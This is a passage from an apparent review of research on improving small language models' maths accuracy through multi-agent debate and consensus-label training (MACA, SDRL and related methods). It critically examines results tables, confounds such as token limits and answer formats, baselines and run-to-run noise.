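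Some of the improvement carries over to other questions. After training on GSM8K, all six models improved on GSM-Plus, by 5.1 points on average. They also gained an average of 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, neither of which involves much arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues think the models learned general habits of reasoning, such as breaking a calculation into parts. But the reward also encourages models to finish in the required format, and that habit would carry over just as well. The smallest models sometimes lost accuracy on new subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA, and Llama-3.2-3B fell by 3.9 on ARC-Challenge after training on GSM-Plus.

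A second round of debate and training brought no further benefit. Across the four models and two benchmarks in the appendix, the best second-round score equals the reported first-round score in one case and is lower in the other seven. With some settings, Llama-3.2-3B dropped to 35.6% on GSM8K and 23.0% on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues link such losses to sampling at a high temperature, which makes responses more random. At a temperature of 1.0, the second round changed the smallest Qwen model's output probabilities about twice as much as at 0.4. Lowering the temperature recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not reliably, and Llama-3.2-3B still fell to 25.1% on GSM-Plus in a longer run at 0.2.

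### Preferring the majority's responses

Samanta and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, use more of what a debate produces in their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). MACA has three copies of a model debate for two rounds, then sorts their second-round responses by whether they agree with the consensus label.

Suppose that two copies end on 595 for the treasure chest and the third on 560. The researchers compared four ways of learning from this debate:

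- SFT imitates the two responses that reached 595. This is their baseline, taken from *Multiagent Finetuning*.
- GRPO keeps only the label. The model writes new responses and earns 1 for each that ends in 595 and 0 for the rest.
- DPO forms two pairs, each with a 595 response as the preferred one and the 560 response as the rejected one.
- KTO uses the same three responses without pairing them, two as good examples and one as bad.

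DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it skips questions on which all three copies agree. The training prompts include the other copies' first-round responses, because the second-round responses reply to them. In the standalone test, the prompt contains only the question.

The experiments used four small models and three sets of mathematics problems: MATH, GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA. The researchers trained each model on 1,500 questions from one set, without their answers, and tested it on 500 others. To save memory, they stored the weights at four-bit precision and limited every response to 256 tokens.

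| Accuracy alone (%) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
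| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Average, with MathQA | 32.7 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

Training with DPO raised the average accuracy of a model answering alone by almost 14 points, to 46.6%. Taken at face value, one answer from the trained model is about as accurate as a debate and vote among three copies of the original model, which scored 46.4% on the same questions using six responses per question.

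Imitation alone did not improve accuracy on average, which fits the small standalone gains in *Multiagent Finetuning*. The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Here DPO beat GRPO by eight points, but Srivastava and colleagues found GRPO ahead of DPO on GSM-Plus at all three model sizes they compared. The results also vary between models. Llama-8B doubled its score on MATH, whereas Phi-4B gained at most 2.8 points there, and only with GRPO. Phi-4B's result also depends on the training run, since it reached 43.3% on MATH after one round in a separate experiment on repeated training. In that experiment, two further rounds raised standalone accuracy by 0.8 points on average, without the collapses reported in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*.

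### Debate against a plain vote

A majority vote over independent answers also produces labels, and it takes less compute than a debate. *TTRL* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning on these labels. ScPO (self-consistency preference optimisation) instead uses DPO to train the model to prefer majority responses to minority ones.

Samanta and colleagues trained their models in both of these ways, using the vote after the first round of debate, and compared the results with DPO on the debate's outcome. Their version of ScPO leaves out the original's weighting of the training examples.

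| Accuracy alone (%) | Untrained | TTRL | ScPO | Debate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
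| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Average | 46.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.4 |

The untrained scores differ from those in the earlier table, by as much as 15 points for Llama-3B on GSM8K, and the paper doesn't explain why. The gains from debate are similar in both tables.

With Qwen-2B, TTRL beat debate by 1.3 points on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other, but both differences are within the variation between runs. Much of debate's average lead over TTRL comes from GSM8K, where TTRL lowered Llama-3B's accuracy by 22.3 points and Llama-8B's by 13.5. In the other six cases, TTRL gained 11.0 points and debate gained 14.1. Debate's advantage in avoiding such large drops may come from DPO rather than from debate itself, since ScPO also uses DPO and avoided them too.

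ScPO is the fairer comparison for that reason, and debate beat it in all eight cases, by 7.6 points on average. This is the best evidence so far that a single model learns something from a debate that it doesn't learn from a vote. But the debate uses six responses per question, and the first-round vote uses only three. A vote over six independent answers would have taken about as much compute as the debate and might have given better labels, as the sceptics' experiments suggest.

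### Correct labels and peers' reasoning

The debate could help by producing better labels, producing better-written responses, or showing the model how other agents reason. Two further experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

To test the consensus labels, Samanta and colleagues replaced them with the known correct answers. With DPO, standalone accuracy averaged 49.1% with ground-truth labels and 51.5% with consensus labels. With GRPO, ground-truth labels did better, averaging 44.5% against 42.8% for consensus labels. With KTO, the two kinds of label mostly gave similar results, except that Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3% to 27.3% with ground-truth training. The researchers conclude that a model's own consensus can substitute for human-checked answers.

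This result is puzzling given the researchers' own data. Across 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses were right, compared with 28.1% of the minority responses, so almost a third of the responses preferred in training were wrong. If the model were learning mathematics from the labels, removing these errors should help. The lack of any clear benefit suggests that it mostly learned something favored by both kinds of label, possibly to finish within the token limit. A response that hits the limit before stating an answer counts as bad under either kind.

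The other experiment kept the same debates but removed the peers' responses from the training prompts. On GSM8K, including the responses raised first-round accuracy by 0.9 points for Llama-3B and by 1.9 for both Phi-4B and Llama-8B, but lowered it by 2.3 for Qwen-2B. On MATH, including them lowered Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.5 points. Averaged over all eight cases, first-round accuracy was 0.4 points higher for models trained without their peers' responses.

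Peers' reasoning did raise the average agent's final-round accuracy in debate, by 2.3 points. Reading other agents' arguments during training thus seems to teach a model to use such arguments, as in the work of Park and colleagues, rather than to solve problems alone. The advantage over ScPO must come mostly from the second-round responses and their labels.

### Answers cut off at 256 tokens

All the MACA results so far come from responses of at most 256 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph. The scoring program also required the final answer in a particular LaTeX format and counted anything it couldn't read as wrong. Many untrained models therefore failed for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Qwen-2B reached the token limit in 82.8% of its responses on MATH.

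The scores on GPQA's science questions show how far this can distort a result. Before training, Qwen-2B scored 0.5%, which is too low to measure what the model knows, since random guessing among four options would score 25%. After training it scored 16.7%, which is still worse than guessing, though the abstract presents it as generalisation to an unseen benchmark. On MathQA, which has five options, training with KTO raised Qwen-2B's score from 5.0% to 22.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

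In their appendices, Samanta and colleagues reply that most of the improvement is real. In one test, they double the limit to 512 tokens for models trained on all three mathematics sets.

| Accuracy alone (%) | Untrained, 256 tokens | Trained, 256 tokens | Untrained, 512 tokens | Trained, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 | 22.6 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 72.0 |
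| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 7.4 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 |

Qwen-2B keeps its gains at the longer limit. Llama-3B keeps about half of its gain on MathQA, less than a third on MATH, and none on GSM8K. For Llama-3B on MATH, allowing the untrained model 512 tokens added 28.8 points, more than the 21.2 points from training.

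A better test allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and none were truncated. At full precision, Llama-3B rose from 45.1% to 60.9% on MathQA after training, and Qwen-2B rose from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH. The MathQA and GSM8K gains are almost as large as with short responses, but the MATH gain is 6.2 points instead of 15.2. The trained models' responses were also 22% to 36% shorter. Gains were similar with four-bit weights. This result and plots comparing the two precisions indicate that the reduced precision isn't responsible for the improvement.

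Samanta and colleagues also calculate that 69% to 100% of the gains come from better reasoning and the rest from completing more answers. This is hard to accept because they attribute none of Qwen-2B's 12.2-point gain on MATH to completion, yet the same model gained 22.4 points without training when it had twice as much room to finish its answers.

Another check uses a more lenient program that accepts phrases such as "The answer is A". Under this program, Qwen-2B's gain on CommonsenseQA fell from 59.6 points to 21.4, so 38.2 points came from better formatting. Its gain fell from 16.3 points to 11.7 on GPQA and from 21.4 to 16.2 on MathQA. Some of the remaining gain may still be due to the 256-token limit, because even a lenient program can't find an answer in a response that stopped before giving one.

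The format objection therefore explains a large part of the headline gains, but probably not all of them. The results at 2,048 tokens are the most reliable, but they cover only three combinations of model and benchmark and exclude Llama-8B, which has the most impressive standalone gains in the main results. The paper also does not report a test with both a generous token limit and the forgiving program, which would show whether the answers improved or were only presented better.

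### How consensus training reinforces shared errors

Training on the majority's answer can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse on some questions. Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that each round of training makes the model answer as a vote of three copies would have. If p is the chance of a right answer, the new chance is:

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its accuracy on that question rises to 64.8%, then 71.6%, then 80.3% over three rounds. If it starts at 40%, its accuracy falls to 35.2%, 28.4% and 19.7%. On a test with 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, average accuracy rises from 54% to about 62% in three rounds. It eventually approaches 70%, with the model always getting the other 30 questions wrong.

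This calculation treats every question separately, but what a model learns from one question can help with another. This may be why *TTRL* reports trained models that beat the majority votes they learned from. The danger is greatest where a model makes the same mistake on many related questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote also discards everything except the winning answer, so a narrow win produces the same label as a unanimous one.

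Discussion can also create a wrong majority. In an example from Samanta and colleagues, a flight leaves at 8 pm, passengers should check in two hours early, and the journey to the airport takes an hour, so the latest time to leave home is 5 pm. Three untrained agents first answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm, so there was no majority. After reading the other responses, the first agent switched to 9 pm. The third kept the right answer and explained the others' mistakes, but was outvoted two to one.

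SFT on this debate would train the model to imitate the responses that say 9 pm. DPO would also make the correct response less likely, because it is the rejected one in both pairs. According to Samanta and colleagues, training can still fix such cases, presumably because right majorities outnumber wrong ones across the dataset. They acknowledge that the method may amplify a model's existing biases and that it needs a model with some initial ability. Qwen-2B solved none of the 40 problems from a 2023 mathematics competition at the 256-token limit, and it still solved none after training.

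*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak, and proposes rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong. It also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. This approach helps when the majority is narrow, but not when nearly all copies share a misconception. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead uses an external tool to check answers before the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

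People often sample a model several times and trust an answer that recurs. Training on consensus makes this check less informative, because it rewards the model for repeating itself whether or not the answer is right. In Qwen-2B's debates on GSM8K, training raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed at the end from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose, and Samanta and colleagues found a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy, but they don't report how often the unanimous groups were wrong.

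## Training one model both to solve and to judge rival solutions

Park and colleagues rewarded agents for revising their answers after reading others, and the agents got better at discussion but not at answering alone. Srivastava and colleagues trained on the question alone and used debate only to find the label. Liu and colleagues introduced Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL) in *Learning from Self-Debate* in January 2026. SDRL trains one model to solve problems from scratch and then to judge which of two of its own conflicting solutions, if either, is right.

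The researchers use ground-truth labels and compare SDRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. This is a stricter baseline than the untrained models used in most of the earlier studies, because it shows whether debate helps beyond practice at solving problems.

### One training step

The underlying algorithm is DAPO, the variant of GRPO. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes two of its changes that matter here. DAPO leaves out questions on which all the responses are right or all are wrong, and it loosens a limit on updates to keep the responses varied. SDRL adds a second stage:

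1. The model sees only the question and writes eight responses.
2. A response scores +1 if its answer matches the ground-truth label and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The program picks two responses with different answers, either at random or by frequency. Frequency pairing takes one response for each of the two most common answers.
4. The model reads the question with both responses and writes eight new ones, or four in the case of the smallest model. The same rule scores them.
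5. DAPO updates the model on both sets of responses.

Suppose four of the eight responses to the treasure chest question give 595, three give 560 and one gives 225. Frequency pairing puts a 595 solution beside a 560 solution, the model's most common mistake. Random pairing might put a 595 solution beside the 225 solution.

The prompt presents one solution as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a different agent's. It tells the model to list the conflicts, find specific errors, switch if the other agent is right, and otherwise defend its own answer. It then asks for a complete solution. With frequency pairing, the researchers shuffle the order of the two solutions. The most common answer is usually right, so if the order were fixed, the model could learn to choose by position. If both solutions are wrong, the instruction to defend the earlier answer is bad advice, and the model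 can earn a reward only by finding the right answer itself.

SDRL rewards each response only for its own answer. A first response gets no reward for helping the model later, unlike in the method of Park and colleagues. The first stage is therefore ordinary training in answering alone, so any gain in standalone accuracy over DAPO has to come from the second stage.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method closely related to SDRL. One model learns both to write a pool of candidate solutions and to combine them into a better one. At test time, the model can combine the resulting solutions again. SDRL uses a narrower version of the combining task, in which the model works with two answers that disagree.

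### Adding private judgment to the martingale model

Liu and colleagues also reply to a theorem by Choi and colleagues, in which agents only count one another's answers and their expected belief in the correct answer doesn't change. Liu and colleagues keep the counts but also have each agent adjust its beliefs by privately critiquing the solutions it has read. The critique adds a fixed total of m units, which the agent divides among the possible answers.

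As before, let S be the sum of an agent's tallies, p its belief in the correct answer and n the number of answers it reads. Let c be the number of critique units that go to the correct answer on average. If the agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, then:

expected new belief = p + (c − mp) / (S + n + m)

The critique advantage, c − mp, is positive when the critique gives the correct answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does.

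For example, an agent might start with 10 units of belief, five of them on the correct answer. Five peers' answers add five units in the same proportion, so 2.5 go to the correct answer on average. The critique adds two units, 1.4 of them to the correct answer. The expected new belief in the correct answer is (5 + 2.5 + 1.4) / (10 + 5 + 2) = 8.9/17, or about 0.524. The formula gives the same result, with a critique advantage of 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a rise of 0.4/17. A critique that split its two units evenly would leave the belief at 0.500, and one that gave only 0.6 units to the correct answer would lower it to about 0.476.

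A critique helps only if it is more accurate than the agent's current belief, which gets harder as the agent improves. If an agent already puts eight of its 10 units on the correct answer, the same 70% critique would lower its belief in that answer from 0.800 to about 0.788. Debate could therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even if the critiques were equally good on both.

A private critique can also increase belief in an answer that no agent has given, which allows for the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues that didn't fit the original model.

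The theorem nearly restates its assumption. It shows that judgment better than an agent's current belief improves that belief, which few sceptics would deny, but it does not show that any language model has such judgment. It is useful for identifying what training should increase. Like the original theorem, it covers the beliefs of individual agents, not their vote.

### Why later rounds add less

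Every round adds to the tallies, so the same critique moves the belief less each time. In the example, each round adds seven units. If the critique advantage stayed at 0.4, the belief would rise by 0.4/17, 0.4/24 and 0.4/31 in the first three rounds, or 2.4, 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points. The theory guarantees a total gain that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In practice, the advantage would shrink too, because a critique of constant quality can add less as the belief rises.

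Meanwhile the vote loses value, because agents that read the same solutions start to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always agree. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent voters, from 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5). Adding more agents helps little, since even an unlimited number with that correlation would count as only two.

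Together, the two effects can make accuracy rise and then fall. Early rounds improve the agents' beliefs while their errors are still fairly independent, but later rounds improve the beliefs less and make the errors more alike. Liu and colleagues found this rise and fall on the competition problems, both with and without SDRL.

The effective number of voters is more useful for intuition than for prediction. The paper uses it to derive an upper bound on the chance of a wrong vote, K / (effective voters × Δ²), where K is again the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead. With two possible answers, a lead of 0.2 and five independent agents, the bound is 2 / (5 × 0.04) = 10. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing for groups of the size used in the experiments.

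### SDRL compared with DAPO

Liu and colleagues trained three open models on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems with known answers. They tested the models on MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, the contest round before AIME.

Standalone accuracy is the average over 32 separate answers to each contest problem and four to each MATH-500 problem. In each debate, five copies of the model answer, read all the others' answers once, and vote again. The table gives the plain average of the four benchmark scores.

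| Average accuracy (%) | DAPO | SDRL, random pairs | SDRL, frequency pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standalone | 30.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first-round vote | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, post-debate | 33.6 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, standalone | 51.1 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, first-round vote | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-debate | 52.9 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, standalone | 52.7 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
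| Qwen3-8B, first-round vote | 54.2 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-debate | 53.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO, reading other agents' answers changes the vote's accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.8 points, which supports the sceptics. With SDRL and frequency pairs, reading those answers raises the vote's accuracy by 1.7 points for the smallest model, 3.5 for the 4B model and 4.9 for the 8B model.

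Most of the group's improvement on the two larger models comes from this better use of other answers. The 8B group gains 8.0 points after debate, of which 2.5 come from a more accurate first-round vote and 5.5 from a larger gain from exchanging answers. For the 4B group, the corresponding figures are 1.4 and 3.4 points.

The standalone gains over DAPO are smaller, at 1.5, 1.3 and 3.6 points with frequency pairing. They are fairly consistent across the benchmarks, as the next table shows.

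| Standalone accuracy (%), DAPO → SDRL with frequency pairs | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 → 65.5 | 48.5 → 49.9 | 7.2 → 9.7 | 3.1 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.9 → 82.2 | 71.9 → 74.2 | 24.8 → 26.6 | 24.9 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 → 85.4 | 77.7 → 80.6 | 26.1 → 32.6 | 23.6 → 26.6 |

Eleven of the 12 scores rise. Random pairing is less reliable. It lowers the 4B model's average to 50.6%, half a point below DAPO. The whole drop comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy falls from 24.9% to 20.4%. The model may learn more from frequency pairing because it has to argue against its most common mistake, but a single set of 30 problems is weak evidence for that explanation.

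Training also made majority votes over many answers more accurate. With as many answers per question as in the standalone test, the 8B model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 58.0% to 65.0%, twice the gain for single answers, and the 4B model's rose from 56.2% to 60.2%. The right answer became the most common one on more questions, including some that the model still often got wrong. By contrast, in the collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw with majority labels, voting became no more accurate than a single answer.

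These large votes are also more accurate than the debates. The 8B model scores 65.0% by vote and 61.6% in a five-agent debate, and the vote also scores higher for the other two models. The comparison is uneven because the votes use 32 responses per question and the debates use ten, and because the researchers ran the two tests with different programs. The paper does not test a vote over ten independent answers, which would be a fair comparison. Still, someone with the trained model and plenty of computing power may get better results by sampling it repeatedly than by having it debate.

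### What changes in the debates

To examine the critique advantage, Liu and colleagues counted how often individual 4B agents changed their answers after one exchange. Agents trained with DAPO changed 5.3% of answers from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.0 points. Agents trained with SDRL and frequency pairs changed 9.4% and 2.2%, respectively, a net gain of 7.2 points. Most of SDRL's improvement over DAPO came from correcting more wrong answers. In Park and colleagues' GSM8K debates, however, the agents' second-turn gains came more from keeping right answers than from correcting wrong ones.

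The net gain measures the critique advantage only indirectly, because it reflects what the agents did and not how they divided their belief. In the theory, counting peers' answers has no effect on average, so a positive net gain suggests useful judgment. Even the DAPO agents show some by this measure, since their average accuracy rises by two points, though the accuracy of their vote rises by only 0.1.

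Exchanging solutions affects individual agents and the group's vote differently, most clearly on MATH-500. After SDRL, an exchange on that benchmark raises the average 4B agent's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowers the accuracy of the group's vote from 87.0% to 85.9%. Agents improve by reading one another's solutions, but their mistakes also become more alike, as expected from the formula for effective voters.

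Liu and colleagues have another explanation for the losses on MATH-500. They suspect that the model knows many of these easy problems from its original training, and that long, wrong solutions then take up most of the shared text and mislead the agents. In one example, the task is to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), and the answer is 2k + 2. Some agents also ask themselves for the coefficient of k and answer 2. Over the following rounds, more agents switch to the wrong answer. At the start, the wrong responses are about three times as long as the right ones. This fits the preference for longer explanations that Srivastava and colleagues noticed in small models.

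The researchers also had a judge grade the 4B agents' critiques on a scale from 0 to 9, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74. Two-thirds of the increase came from more specific criticism and closer engagement with the other agents' solutions. The score for whether the criticism was correct rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3, and it barely changed on AIME 2024. The trained agents revise much better than before, but most of their criticism on hard problems is still wrong or incomplete, so they may be better at recognising a good solution than at explaining the flaws in a bad one.

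The skill carries over to debates unlike those in training, which used only two solutions and a different prompt. SDRL beat DAPO after debate with three, five and seven agents, as well as when each agent read only some of the others' responses and when a central agent combined the answers. In a mixed team of three 4B agents and two 3B agents, post-debate accuracy was 55.4% with SDRL and 52.4% with DAPO.

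### Extra training

SDRL trains on more responses than its baseline, DAPO, so some of its advantage could come from extra practice. In each step, DAPO uses 2,048 responses, eight for each of 256 questions. SDRL adds debates built from 128 questions. If each question supplies one pair, the two larger models write up to 1,024 extra responses per step (50% more), and the smallest writes up to 512 (25% more). SDRL doesn't train on all of these, because it discards debates in which every new response earns the same score. Such debates became more common as the model improved, so most of the debate training took place early.

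Liu and colleagues tested this objection by training the 4B model with SDRL for 125 steps instead of 200. By the count above, that run used about 384,000 responses, compared with DAPO's 409,600. Its post-debate accuracy was 55.8%, still 2.9 points above DAPO's, and its exchange gain was 4.0 points, compared with 0.1 for DAPO. Extra computation therefore can't easily explain the improvement in debating.

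But the first-round vote of the shorter run was 51.8%, a point below DAPO's 52.8%. The paper gives no standalone score for this run, and the vote, which dropped mainly on the 40 AMC problems, is only a rough substitute. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the 4B model answers better before debate when it has no more training than the baseline. Liu and colleagues conclude that SDRL's gains come from debate data and not from more computation, but their evidence supports this only for debating, not for answering alone.

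A better control would give DAPO the same number of extra responses, as additional steps or as more answers per question, and then score each model answering alone. This is needed because SDRL's second stage asks for a full solution and bases the reward on its final answer, so the model also gets more practice at writing correct solutions, whether or not it learns anything from the comparison with a rival. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the idea that judging helps solving. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, they improved a model's programming by training it only to rank candidate programs.

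### Chance and the choice of baseline

In the four-benchmark average, 100 contest problems carry three-quarters of the weight and the 500 problems of MATH-500 carry the rest. If a model goes from never solving a particular AIME problem to always solving it, the average rises by 0.8 points. The 4B model's standalone gain of 1.3 points is therefore equivalent to fewer than two such problems.

The researchers reduced the noise from sampling by averaging 32 answers to each contest problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's score on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points between single runs. Averages over many answers are much steadier, though *TGRL* (2026) still found standard deviations of typically one to four points when it repeated 16-answer averages on AIME and AMC. For SDRL's averages over four benchmarks, the standard error of the difference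 between two models is at most about one point if the answers are independent. The 8B model's gain of 3.6 points is well above that, but the other two gains are not.

Testing one trained model repeatedly does not measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again with a different random seed. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their seed scored up to 2.1 points apart on most benchmarks and 4.0 points apart on GPQA. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the usual sampling error. These studies used other models and methods, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that chance differences between training runs could account for the gains of 1.3 and 1.5 points and could have inflated the gain of 3.6.

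A second run of the 8B baseline would be especially useful. With DAPO, the 8B model is only 1.6 points more accurate than the 4B model when answering alone, and it is less accurate on AIME 2025. If this run went unusually badly, SDRL's largest standalone gain is partly due to a weak baseline. DAPO may also benefit little from the larger model size, while debate training benefits more.

In an earlier paper, SDRL's lead author trained Qwen2.5-3B with DAPO on the same problem collection but with four times as many responses per step. The average over the same four benchmarks was 30.7%, almost identical to that of SDRL's DAPO baseline, but AMC accuracy was 58.4% instead of 48.5%, and MATH-500 accuracy was 50.4% instead of 64.5%. On AIME 2024, the earlier run reached 9.5% without any debate, close to SDRL's 9.7%. The two papers sampled and extracted answers differently, which may explain much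 of this. The earlier scores therefore don't refute SDRL's gain on the smallest model, but they do show that ordinary choices about training and testing can shift individual scores by more than debate training did.

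## Do standalone answers gain more than ordinary training would give?

The table sets out the standalone results of eight debate-training studies. Where a study used several models, the figures are plain averages over them.

| Study | Models | Source of labels | Accuracy alone (%), before → after | Control without debate, alone (%) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and colleagues | Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2 | Correct answers | Shown only in graphs | SFT, shown only in graphs | – |
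| Subramaniam and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Phi-3, Mistral, LLaMA-3 | Consensus after debate | MATH: 39.0 → 41.3 | None scored alone | Standard error of 1.2 to 2.3 for each model |
| Park and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | Verifier trained on correct answers | GSM8K: 60.9 → 60.4 (turn-2 model), 61.1 (turn-3 model) | None | Not reported; about 1.3 from the number of questions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 and two Llama models, 1.5B to 14B | Consensus after debate | GSM-Plus: 57.6 → 66.5 | None | Not reported |
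| Samanta and colleagues | Qwen-2B, Llama-3B, Phi-4B, Llama-8B | Consensus after debate | MATH and GSM8K: 46.1 → 59.4 | 51.8 (ScPO), 49.9 (TTRL) | Standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 over three seeds |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Scores from other agents | Seven benchmarks: 54.2 → 56.2 | 55.5 (TTRL) | Average of five evaluation runs |
| *Learning from Self-Debate* (SDRL) | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | Correct answers | Four maths sets: not given → 47.0 | 44.9 (DAPO) | Not reported |
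| *MADA-RL* | A 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Correct answers | Five maths sets: 36.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 and 36.9 (LoRA versions of STILL-3 and DeepScaleR) | Standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 |

These figures let readers compare the debate-trained model with its own starting point and with the same model after equally long training on the same questions without debate. Only the comparison with ordinary training shows what debate contributes. If debate training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 56%, but ordinary training would have raised it to 55%, debate accounts for one point of the six-point gain.

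Most of the trained models scored higher than they did before training, by up to 13 points on average. Park and colleagues' models, which were never trained to answer alone, are the clearest exception.

The evidence that debate training beats ordinary training is weaker. Debate training leads ScPO by 7.6 points, DAPO by 2.1 and TTRL by 0.7. In both Samanta and colleagues' study and the SDRL study, debate training used more generated responses per question than the controls did, so neither study's comparison was matched.

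*MADA-RL* can't show whether debate training adds more than ordinary training, although it has the smallest errors in the table. Its generators trained on bare questions with GRPO, so their gain of 0.6 points is a result of ordinary training. That gain is about the same as the gains of 0.2 and 0.8 points in the two LoRA controls. The critics trained on other agents' answers, but the paper gives no score for a critic answering alone.

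Subramaniam and colleagues trained a control on majority votes without debate, but scored it only by majority vote. On MATH, this training raised majority-vote accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across the four models, while training on debates raised single-answer accuracy by 2.3 points. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that debates were better training data.

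### More practice on the same questions

Debate training usually has a model write more, read more and go through more updates than ordinary training does. The amount of training can matter a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 2,000 randomly chosen questions from GSM-Plus, and separately on the full pool of 10,552. The models averaged 57.5% after training on 2,000 questions, no better than before training, and 66.7% after training on the full pool.

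The labels came from debates in both cases, so the nine-point difference comes from the amount of training material. A control trained on less material than the debate model could score lower for that reason alone.

More training material doesn't always raise scores, though. In an earlier DAPO run by SDRL's lead author, Qwen2.5-3B trained on four times as many responses per step and had almost the same average score as SDRL's baseline. SDRL's shorter run, which came closest to a matched test, kept its lead over DAPO after debate but not in the first-round vote.

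Ordinary technical choices can also have larger effects than debate. When *MADA-RL* retrained DeepScaleR and STILL-3 with LoRA, the models scored 2.4 and 3.2 points lower than the originals when answering alone. Both drops are larger than SDRL's average standalone lead over DAPO. The paper attributes the original models' advantage to their larger datasets, but the LoRA versions used the same datasets, so LoRA or some other difference in the retraining is a likelier cause.

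### Gains from uninformative rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise some models' maths scores even when the rewards contain no information about the right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
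|---|---|
| It gives the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It gives the majority answer of the original model | 27.1 |
| It gives a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

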